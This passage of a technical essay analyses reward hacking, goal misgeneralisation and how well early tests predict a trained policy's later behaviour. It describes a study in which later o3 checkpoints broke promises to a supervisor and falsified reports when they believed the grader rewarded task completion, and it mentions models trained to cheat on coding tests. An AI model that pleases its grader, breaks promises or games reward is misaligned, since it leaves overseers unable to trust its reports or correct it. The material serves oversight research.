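Pan and colleagues tested whether those failures came only from proxies that had little relation to the true reward. For each model size, they took one checkpoint from the first 1% of training and another from the point where proxy reward was highest. They then calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward across 30 rollouts of each checkpoint. Most proxies showed a strong positive correlation early on, but reward hacking still followed. At the later checkpoint, the correlation was lower but still high.

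Chance events in the simulator may explain why the correlation stays high even after average true reward has fallen. On a day with few cars, speeds are higher and commutes shorter whatever the policy does, so proxy and true reward rise and fall together across rollouts. A correlation that arises this way is little evidence of whether the policy's choices are good.

The proxies with the highest correlations did not lead to hacking, and those with negative correlations led to the most. An overseer could have used the test to discard the worst proxies, but many of the positive results in between would have been falsely reassuring. Thirty rollouts also give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the measured value is 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.73.

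Later work built this pattern into the definition of reward hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a score a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy produces. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control and the training of a language model on human feedback, they found that the correlation was positive under the base policy but broke down under optimisation, and true reward ended below its starting level.

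Under this definition, a score must pass a correlation test to count as a proxy, so every proxy that a policy can hack has passed one. A positive correlation therefore cannot distinguish the proxies that will fail from the rest. The strength of the correlation does provide some information. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a more strongly correlated proxy needs a smaller penalty for leaving the base policy.

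The two studies also had opposite results for one proxy, which uses average speed in place of commute time. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation, their only one. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation, using a base policy that imitates human drivers. They measured it across individual states and actions, while Pan and colleagues compared whole rollouts. Whether a proxy agrees with the goal at the start can therefore depend on which policy the overseer samples and how the overseer measures agreement.

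The definition is still in use, for instance in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), but it is lenient for an overseer, because a run that has passed its turning point and lost nine tenths of its gains does not yet count as hacked.

### Good scores for the wrong reason

A policy can also go wrong when the reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. The agents learned to play well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the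 coin.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new setting the agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agents that reached it went through and kept going in all 114 trials.

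In CoinRun, the agent could have trained on the same levels indefinitely, and its score would still have perfectly matched what its designers wanted. An overseer would therefore have found no turning point during training, whereas with a latent flaw, further training eventually separates proxy reward from quality.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels revealed the difference and largely corrected it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level taught the agent to find them anywhere. Sometimes more variety is needed. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept using that location as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large region.

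Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether the goal an agent learns can be predicted. They trained agents, some in one stage and some in two, to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, most of them unlike anything in training. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even where training had not determined them. Goals from the first stage often persisted after a second stage that never rewarded them, so a habit that happens to earn reward early in training may persist after it stops doing so.

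Brown and Young can partly predict these preferences from an agent's training history, so an overseer may be able to do better than guess. General rules are less dependable. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow an object's shape more than its colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### Policies that follow the grader

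"Go right" is a crude substitute goal that an overseer can expose by moving the coin once. A capable language model could learn the more general goal of doing whatever its grader will reward, and it would then adapt to every new test that an overseer graded. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training might favour such a goal because a single goal that applies in every context is reinforced in all of them, while a narrower habit is reinforced only where it works.

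In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback contains no mistakes. In their example, developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather from station reports. They can check its answers about temperature or rainfall but have no measurement of sunshine. An honest system always gives its own best estimate, while another system gives the answer that the evaluator would mark as correct. The two systems give the same answer to every question that the developers can check.

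The theorem rules out certainty but does not show how often training produces one system or the other. It assumes that the method does not favour any system over others that are equally capable, so a learning algorithm with a natural bias towards honest answers could still do well. The theorem also does not cover methods that inspect a model's internal activity.

To find out whether real models behave this way, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI had to create situations where pleasing the grader and doing what the developers want lead to different actions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did so by changing what a model believes about its grader. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. The procedure goes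 as follows:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world where the grader rewards one coding style and some other authority prefers the opposite style.
2. Train a copy of the model on them. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copy cannot simply imitate an example.
3. Train a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
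4. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks and measure how often each uses the first style.

If the first copy uses that style more often than the second does, the model sides with the grader. The documents need two authorities because models in early trials with only one often inferred that all the parties wanted the same thing.

The researchers tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, using three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and four authorities (the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law). Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while preferences among the other three authorities changed comparatively little.

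They also tried a choice with more at stake. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the job without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise:

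| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed that the grader rewards task completion, the odds of a broken promise about doubled at the early checkpoint. At the late checkpoint, the same belief multiplied the odds by almost 70. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

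If a late checkpoint kept its promises in an ordinary evaluation, an overseer could not tell whether it would keep them when it thought the grader wanted something else. The early checkpoint's behaviour depended much less on the grader, so an overseer who had tested for this dependence early in training would have got a mildly reassuring answer that was accurate at the time but badly out of date by the end.

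The method's results fit the known training of two other models. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, and its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, also trained to cheat, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. But when the researchers themselves trained a model to please users, the method still showed it leaning slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training.

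The evidence for growth over time comes from one training run, in which the increase was smaller and less certain on realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma. The method also changes the model it measures. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model more honest, probably because they drew attention to promise-keeping. The researchers checked several alternative explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb documents better, and found that none accounted for the trend.

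Early agreement does not protect an overseer against a policy that pleases its scorer. Suppose the overseer starts with probabilities of 70% for a sound proxy, 20% for a latent flaw and 10% for such a policy. If the policy is as likely as a sound proxy to produce early agreement, then early agreement raises the policy's probability slightly, to 10.1%.

The usual remedy is more varied training, which might make matters worse. More varied levels did teach the CoinRun agents to look for the coin. But *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, because it works in every environment, unlike narrower habits. This is still a hypothesis, but if it holds for real models, variety removes crude substitutes such as "go right" and favours reward-seeking, the substitute that is hardest to detect.

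### Errors that do no harm

Many flaws in a proxy are harmless, although the discussion so far has treated them as dangers. Four of the nine proxies in the table above did no damage as models grew, and in the survey of small random environments only 19.3% of data points showed any drop in true reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that scoring errors can be harmful, benign or beneficial, depending on which outputs they affect and how often the policy produces those outputs at the start of training.

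Their analysis covers a simplified policy that answers a single prompt and learns in tiny steps from exact averages. In the simplest version, where training on one output does not carry over to others, each output's log-probability (up to a shift common to all outputs) grows at the rate

π(y) × (r̃(y) − average proxy reward)

where π(y) is the output's current probability and r̃(y) is its proxy reward. As with the exploits discussed earlier, growth depends on how common an output is and how far it beats the average, so two kinds of error are usually benign. One is a wrong score that still lies below the policy's starting average, unless the output was in truth the best available. The other is a wrong score for an output that the policy hardly ever produces.

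Beneficial errors are more surprising. Suppose that a policy produces an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. If training uses the true reward, the excellent answer grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the mediocre one at 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.28, more than 17 times as fast. The policy settles on the mediocre answer and may take a long time to leave it. If a proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, that answer no longer grows, and the policy moves directly towards the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

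They found a similar effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that had to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving a reward only when it followed both could teach it both.

These results give less reason for alarm, since an imperfect proxy may be harmless and occasionally better than a perfect one. But they don't make early agreement stronger evidence of safety. If training on a proxy with errors can raise true reward faster than training on the true reward, a steep early rise doesn't show that the proxy's scores are accurate.

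The theorem about rare outputs actually supports the Bayes calculation. It compares a policy trained on a flawed proxy with one trained on the true reward, where the two rewards differ only on a set of outputs Z. The two policies stay within a distance ε of each other up to time T if the starting probability of Z is at most

2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T))

Here ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any group of outputs, Δ is the largest scoring error, and B measures the size of the features that the policy uses to tell outputs apart. If ε is 0.0001, the two policies' chances of passing any test that judges the quality of 500 outputs differ by at most 500 × 0.0001, or five percentage points, which is the gap between 90% and 95% in the calculation.

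The guarantee also holds only for a limited training time. With B equal to 1, each extra unit of training time divides the permitted starting probability by about 22,000. An error that is benign under the theorem for a short run may therefore be a latent flaw in a longer one.

There is also no good way yet to tell in advance which errors matter. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each, and compared the actual improvement with several measures of reward-model accuracy. Measures that ignored errors that were probably harmless usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

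### Is early agreement a trap?

Harm often follows early agreement, but the evidence for this comes mainly from proxies that researchers built to fail or optimised until they failed. Calling early agreement a trap overstates the evidence, because it implies that harm usually follows. A developer who has a decent proxy and plans a short run may never have this problem.

The word also suggests that agreement is itself a bad sign, which is true only if agreement is more likely with a flawed proxy than with a sound one. That may sometimes be the case. In the CHERRL experiments, the policy tended to first exploit features that went with good answers early on, and a policy that follows its score might show smoother agreement than one that occasionally does the right thing when the score mistakenly penalizes it. But the effect can only be small, because a sound proxy nearly always produces agreement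 too. Even if every harmful flaw came with perfect early agreement, seeing that agreement would raise the probability of a flaw only from 20% to 20.8%.

The early gains are also real, and a developer who has saved a checkpoint can return to them after a decline. "Trap" is a better description of the overseer's reasoning than of this period of training. An overseer who assumes that 95% of harmful flaws show up early will conclude from a good start that the risk is 1.3%. If only 10% of them show up early, the risk is 19.1%, almost 15 times as high.

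## What can tests on early outputs prove once the policy has changed?

Suppose an overseer reads 300 randomly chosen outputs from an early checkpoint and finds nothing wrong. The overseer can then estimate an upper limit on how often that checkpoint fails. The same limit applies to a later checkpoint only if the two fail at similar rates, which the 300 outputs cannot show.

Testing a random sample of one policy's outputs bounds the share of bad outputs that policy produces, and therefore what to expect from future samples of it, but gives no such bound for a changed policy. The same restriction applies to ordinary tests of machine-learning models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) write in *Accuracy on the Line* that a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution.

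Tests on early outputs can still be informative about a later policy if its outputs resemble the early ones. Age alone is not a reason to discount the tests, just as physicists still trust last year's measurements of the electron's mass. An overseer needs a specific reason to expect the later outputs to differ, and training provides one because every update changes the policy's outputs according to the proxy's scores.

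The failure rate can change by no more than the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. If the new policy's KL divergence from the tested one is k nats, this distance is at most √(k/2). A move of 0.02 nats could therefore raise the failure rate by as much as 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100 points and no longer rules out any failure rate, and the larger summariser of Stiennon and colleagues ended about 14 nats from its starting policy.

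### What 300 clean outputs rule out

If each output fails independently with probability p, the chance that n outputs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The overseer wants the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the overseer checks 300 outputs and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It has been in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

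The rule covers only failures that the test would detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If an overseer's raters notice only half of all failures, 300 clean outputs give an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate.

AI safety tests often find no failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 rollouts. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930.

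Many exploits are rarer than that at the start of training. In the exposure study described earlier, 19 of 174,760 responses from the untouched policy matched any of the 14 exploit patterns. The chance that a test of 300 outputs contains none of them is

(1 − 19/174,760)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

The overseer would have to read about 27,600 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one such response. Training at 256 rollouts per step produces that many outputs in 108 steps. When Lyu and colleagues trained the untouched policy for 300 steps against a vulnerable judge, it produced five such responses in 76,800 rollouts. That was too few for any exploit to take hold in that run, but a reader of 300 early outputs could not have known how close the policy was to finding one.

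A clean test is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares pairs of hypotheses in which one failure rate is twice the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it divides them by only 1.3. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether, and the argument is convincing for frequent kinds of harm. But a clean test is weak evidence against a latent flaw. If an overseer initially assigns a 20% probability to a flaw whose exploit appears in 19 of 174,760 outputs, 300 clean outputs lower that probability to 19.5%.

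Kaur also lists representative test data as a separate requirement from a large enough sample. Reading 30,000 outputs from the early checkpoint would tighten the limit on barrel A to 0.01% but would not reduce the uncertainty about barrel B.

### Training selects the scorer's mistakes

Data can change for reasons unrelated to a model's errors, such as new users, new topics or a new camera. Optimisation, however, shifts the data towards outputs that the scorer rates highly, including some that it rates highly by mistake.

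Suppose all of a policy's outputs have a true reward of 0. The scorer rates 998 in every 1,000 correctly. It overrates one of the other two by 3 points and underrates the other by 3 points, so its average error is zero. If a new topic makes both kinds of mistake ten times as common, the average error is still zero.

The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows that training affects the two mistakes very differently. At λ = 2, overrated outputs rise from 0.1% to 29% of outputs, and underrated ones fall to about two in a million. At λ = 3, where the penalty is weaker, 89% of outputs are overrated. The scorer hasn't changed, so it would still pass a test on the original outputs.

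### When old accuracy predicts new accuracy

In practice, performance on old and new data often moves together. Miller and colleagues measured the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models, mostly image classifiers, on data like their training data and on data from a different source. They rescaled both accuracies in a standard way and plotted one against the other. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, so researchers call the pattern "accuracy on the line".

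| Old data | New data | Variation explained by the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a later collection of the same kind | 99.7% |
| ImageNet, a large photo collection | ImageNet-V2, a later collection of the same kind | 99.6% |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 98.4% |
| Wildlife cameras | Wildlife cameras in other places | 88.1% for pretrained models, 53.6% for others |

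Models often did worse on the new data, but by a predictable amount. When Miller and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models after every pass through the training data, the same line relating performance on the old data to performance on the new data explained 99% of the variation. This is probably the best empirical argument for trusting early tests, since a model that improved on the old data reliably improved on the new data too.

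They also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images, models detect breast cancer in samples from a hospital not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than chance) to 95% on the new one. Adding a certain kind of random noise to photos also broke the pattern.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked at Camelyon17 more closely. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Among models built on the same network, those with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. The differences in accuracy on familiar hospitals were small, but the pattern appeared for nearly all ten networks. They found similar reversals, to varying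 degrees, in four of five other datasets. In two of these, choosing when to stop training based on accuracy on the old data missed the point where the model did best on the new data.

Teney and colleagues also explain how earlier studies could have missed this. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trend disappeared. The reversal occurred between earlier and later versions of the same model, so comparing only finished models cannot reveal it.

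The amount of training mattered too in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), which added wrong labels to a satellite-image dataset that also contained a misleading shortcut. Among models trained until they fitted even the wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on old data had lower accuracy on new data. When training stopped before that point, the two accuracies rose together as usual, so an overseer who checked early would have found nothing wrong.

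Later work suggests that the line depends partly on the choice of test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that popular benchmarks show the pattern because they leave out the harmful kind of shift, in which a shortcut that worked on the old data starts to mislead. Averages can also hide such a shift. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of new examples on which more accurate models did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the new data, even though the overall trend was positive. The search involved training thousands of models, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. The overseer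 of a single large run cannot do that.

For an overseer, the exceptions matter less than how the new data was produced. In all of these studies, people collected it without reference to the model's errors, and the images stayed the same whatever the model did. A policy in training produces its own new data, and the reward model's errors affect what that data contains. Accuracy on the line is therefore good evidence that a model will work on next year's satellite images, but much weaker evidence that a reward model will stay accurate on text from a policy trained to score well on it.

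### A guarantee that extends to the new policy

With some information about how far the policy has moved, a test on old outputs can support a guarantee about new ones. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose definition of a correlated proxy appeared in the last section, prove a theorem of this kind. It uses four quantities:

- r is the correlation between proxy reward and true reward under the base policy.
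- G̃ is the policy's gain in average proxy reward over the base policy, divided by the standard deviation of proxy reward under the base policy.
- G is the same for true reward.
- χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies' visit frequencies differ. If μ(s, a) is how often the new policy takes action a in state s, and μ₀(s, a) is how often the base policy does, then χ² is the average of μ/μ₀ − 1 over the new policy's visits.

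The theorem states that

G ≥ (1/r) × (G̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²))

It holds for any new policy that never does anything the base policy would never do.

The proof splits the proxy, measured in standard deviations, into r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder averages zero and has variance 1 − r². A policy at distance χ² from the base policy can raise the remainder's average by at most the remainder's standard deviation times √χ². The theorem assumes the worst case, where the policy's whole change in behaviour went into increasing the remainder, and attributes only the rest of the proxy gain to the true reward.

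Suppose the correlation r is 0.9 and proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. Then √(1 − r²) is 0.436. At χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain in true reward is (1 − 0.436)/0.9, or about 0.63 standard deviations. The guaranteed gain falls to 0.43 at χ² = 2 and reaches zero at χ² = 1/0.19, or about 5.3. No policy can raise the proxy by a full standard deviation with a χ² below 1, so 0.63 is the best guarantee available for that rise in proxy reward.

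Best-of-n sampling is a convenient example of how the guarantee changes as optimisation continues, because its χ² has an exact formula, (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table assumes a single prompt, normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.9. Gains are in standard deviations.

| Outputs to choose from | Gain in proxy reward | χ² | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
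| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 15.3 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.3 | −0.10 |

The guarantee rises and then falls, much like the gold-reward curves. When it is negative, the correlation alone can't rule out a loss at that distance, but true reward may still have risen. If the proxy and true reward were jointly normal, for example, choosing among 64 outputs would raise true reward by about 2.1 standard deviations.

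Reinforcement learning usually goes far beyond this range. A policy k nats from its starting point has a χ² of at least eᵏ − 1. The larger summariser moved 14 nats, so its χ² is at least about 1.2 million. With a correlation of 0.9, the theorem would guarantee an improvement only if proxy reward had risen by more than 478 standard deviations. The guarantee is also sensitive to r, which the overseer has to estimate from ratings of the base policy's outputs. If the correlation is really 0.8 rather than 0.9, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees an improvement only while χ² is below 2.8.

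### Five environments

The theorem also suggests training a policy to maximise proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in five environments. Three were the traffic, pandemic and blood-glucose simulators from the study of nine flawed proxies. In the fourth, they trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. The fifth was a small grid world in which a robot has to water tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes appear watered.

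The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, so −1 beats −2.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit frequencies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
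| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five environments, whereas optimising it with the χ² penalty improved on the base policy in each one. The usual KL penalty, which compares the probabilities of individual actions, made almost no difference in the pandemic and glucose simulators. In the glucose simulator, a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, which looks like a small change, and still leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this general kind on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. For a language model that writes one reply to one prompt, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visit frequencies.

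These results show what the method can do with a well-chosen penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one that gave the highest true reward, but an overseer would not know the true reward. Strength mattered a great deal in the language-model experiment, where a χ² penalty about a third as strong as the best one left true reward at 14.05, well below the base policy's. The researchers did not train the language model on its "true" reward, because they found that with enough optimisation a policy could hack that as well.

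### Low error and high regret

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on held-out outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a low error ensures a high correlation r with the true reward. If the mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. But both the error and the correlation are defined over the base policy's outputs, and a policy trained on the reward model may produce different ones.

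Suppose that a policy can give three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Share of the base policy's outputs | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Useless | 49.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | 0.01% | −1 | 2 |

The reward model is wrong about one output in 10,000, with a mean squared error of 0.0009 and a correlation of 0.998 with true reward. Yet the policy that scores highest under this model always gives the harmful answer. Its regret, the gap between the best achievable true reward and the true reward the trained policy receives, is 2, the largest possible.

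Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For a given data distribution, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are distributions on which a reward model can be that accurate and still lead to a policy with high regret. In the example, an error below about 0.0004 would be safe, because the reward model could not rank the harmful answer first. If the base policy gave the harmful answer a tenth as often, that threshold would be ten times lower. The rarer an output is in the test data, the less a mistake about it adds to the average error, but the mistake has its full effect once a policy learns to produce that output.

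The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues handles this case correctly. The policy that always gives the harmful answer has a χ² of 9,999, and its proxy reward is 3 standard deviations above the base policy's. Despite the correlation of 0.998, the theorem's lower bound on the change in true reward is about −3 standard deviations, almost exactly the actual change. An overseer who knew the correlation precisely and tracked χ² would therefore not have been falsely reassured. But estimating the correlation accurately requires a sample that includes the harmful answer. Without it, the sample correlation is 1, and the theorem appears to guarantee a gain in true reward of 3 standard deviations.

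### Reweighting old outputs

An overseer who has ratings of early outputs might try to reuse them for the new policy. Importance weighting does this by weighting each rating by how likely the new policy is to produce that output, relative to the old one. If the new policy is three times as likely to produce an output, its rating counts three times. With enough ratings, the weighted average approaches the new policy's true reward, even if the new policy has produced no outputs.

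The difficulty is that a few outputs soon carry nearly all the weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of ordinary ratings that would give about the same precision. For n ratings it is approximately

n / (1 + χ²)

where χ² is the same quantity as before. With 10,000 ratings of the base policy's outputs, an overseer has the equivalent of 5,000 for a policy at χ² = 1, and about 1,600 where the guarantee in the worked example ran out. For best-of-64 sampling the figure is 310. For the summariser at 14 nats it is less than a hundredth of a single rating.

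The collapse may not be visible in the data. In the example with three answers, suppose training has produced a policy that gives the good answer half the time and the harmful answer half the time, so its true reward averages zero. Good answers are as common as before and get a weight of 1, useless answers get a weight of 0, and harmful answers get a weight of 5,000. A sample of 300 old outputs has a 97% chance of containing no harmful answer. If it contains none, the overseer has about 150 good answers with equal weights, and the weighted average is 1.0. The only clue is that the weights average about 0.5 instead of 1, because the missing half belongs to outputs that the old policy almost never wrote.

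Reweighting is more useful in the opposite direction, from a model that fails often to one that fails rarely. Reichherzer and colleagues use it this way. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords with a function that always takes the same time, so that an attacker learns nothing from the delay. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. Two thousand rollouts typically contained no failure, and measuring the rates before and after fine-tuning by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand. Their method has three steps:

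1. Amplify. Reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the probability of each token, and continue past the original model until failures are common.
2. Locate. Choose how far to go using unlabelled outputs, stopping before nearly every output is a failure.
3. Estimate. Label up to about 1,000 outputs from the amplified model and work back to the original rate, either by reweighting the failures or by extrapolating from how quickly they become more common.

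Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct measurement, for failures as rare as one in 100,000. Reweighting was more accurate when the model had to write one short expression. When the model had to write whole functions, reweighting's estimates were sometimes far off, because the failures took several forms and the amplified model did not always produce all of them.

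This method makes rare failures much easier to measure in a model that already exists. It needs the token probabilities from both versions of the model and an exact description of the failure. An overseer could use it to check a late checkpoint for a known exploit, but early outputs alone would not be enough.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

When the outcome doctors care about is slow or costly to observe, a trial may measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Kaur compares this to AI testing and notes that a surrogate supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population. A well-known heart trial shows that even predicting the outcome is not enough.

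In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors widely prescribed several drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did prevent them. Researchers first gave patients the drugs and kept only those whose extra beats were suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on a drug or switch to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

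Every patient in that comparison had already shown early success on the surrogate. The correlation between extra beats and deaths was real, but a badly damaged heart probably causes both, so suppressing the beats would leave the damage in place. The drugs also had harmful effects of their own, which no study of untreated patients could have revealed.

A correlation across rollouts resembles the correlation across patients. It shows that, at one level of optimisation, outputs with higher proxy reward tend to be better. The overseer wants to know what happens to quality when training pushes proxy reward up, which requires a comparison across levels of optimisation. The relationship within a level and the relationship across levels can have opposite signs. Suppose that an early checkpoint earns 8 on both proxy and true reward for easy prompts, and 4 on both for hard ones. A later checkpoint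 earns a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of 6 on easy prompts, and 6 and 2 on hard ones. Within each checkpoint, proxy and true reward are perfectly correlated. Between the checkpoints, proxy reward rises by 2 on every prompt and true reward falls by 2. Prompt difficulty produces the correlation within each checkpoint, as the damaged heart did among the patients and the number of cars on the road did in the traffic simulator.

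The comparison with medicine is inexact in a way that helps the overseer. A drug acts on the body by its own route, whereas training works mostly by making high-scoring outputs more common. In the idealised training described earlier, the immediate effect of a little more optimisation on true reward equals the covariance between proxy and true reward over the current policy's outputs. With many prompts, the effect is the average of the within-prompt covariances. An overseer who compares several answers to the same prompt therefore removes the effect of differences in prompt difficulty and learns something about the next small step of training. In the example, that comparison could have revealed the problem, which the correlation across prompts could not.

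Tests on early outputs provide evidence only about the next step of training. To validate a surrogate for a class of drugs, medical researchers look for trials in which treatments changed the surrogate and then check whether the real outcome changed with it. Overseers can test a proxy reward similarly by comparing it with a trusted measure of quality at a series of checkpoints with increasing levels of optimisation, but the results apply only to the range those checkpoints span.

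## Which measurements give warning before the split is visible?

An overseer who compares proxy reward with a trusted measure at each checkpoint learns about a split only after quality has begun to fall. A warning has to come from something that changes sooner. Four properties determine how useful it is:

- **Lead time:** the number of training steps between the alarm and the turning point, although studies often count to a later event that is easier to see.
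- **False alarms:** how often the measurement raises an alarm in a healthy run.
- **Cost:** the computing and human effort it takes, including any human ratings.
- **Independence:** whether it uses information that the proxy lacks. A measurement with the same flaw as the proxy will miss the policy exploiting that flaw.

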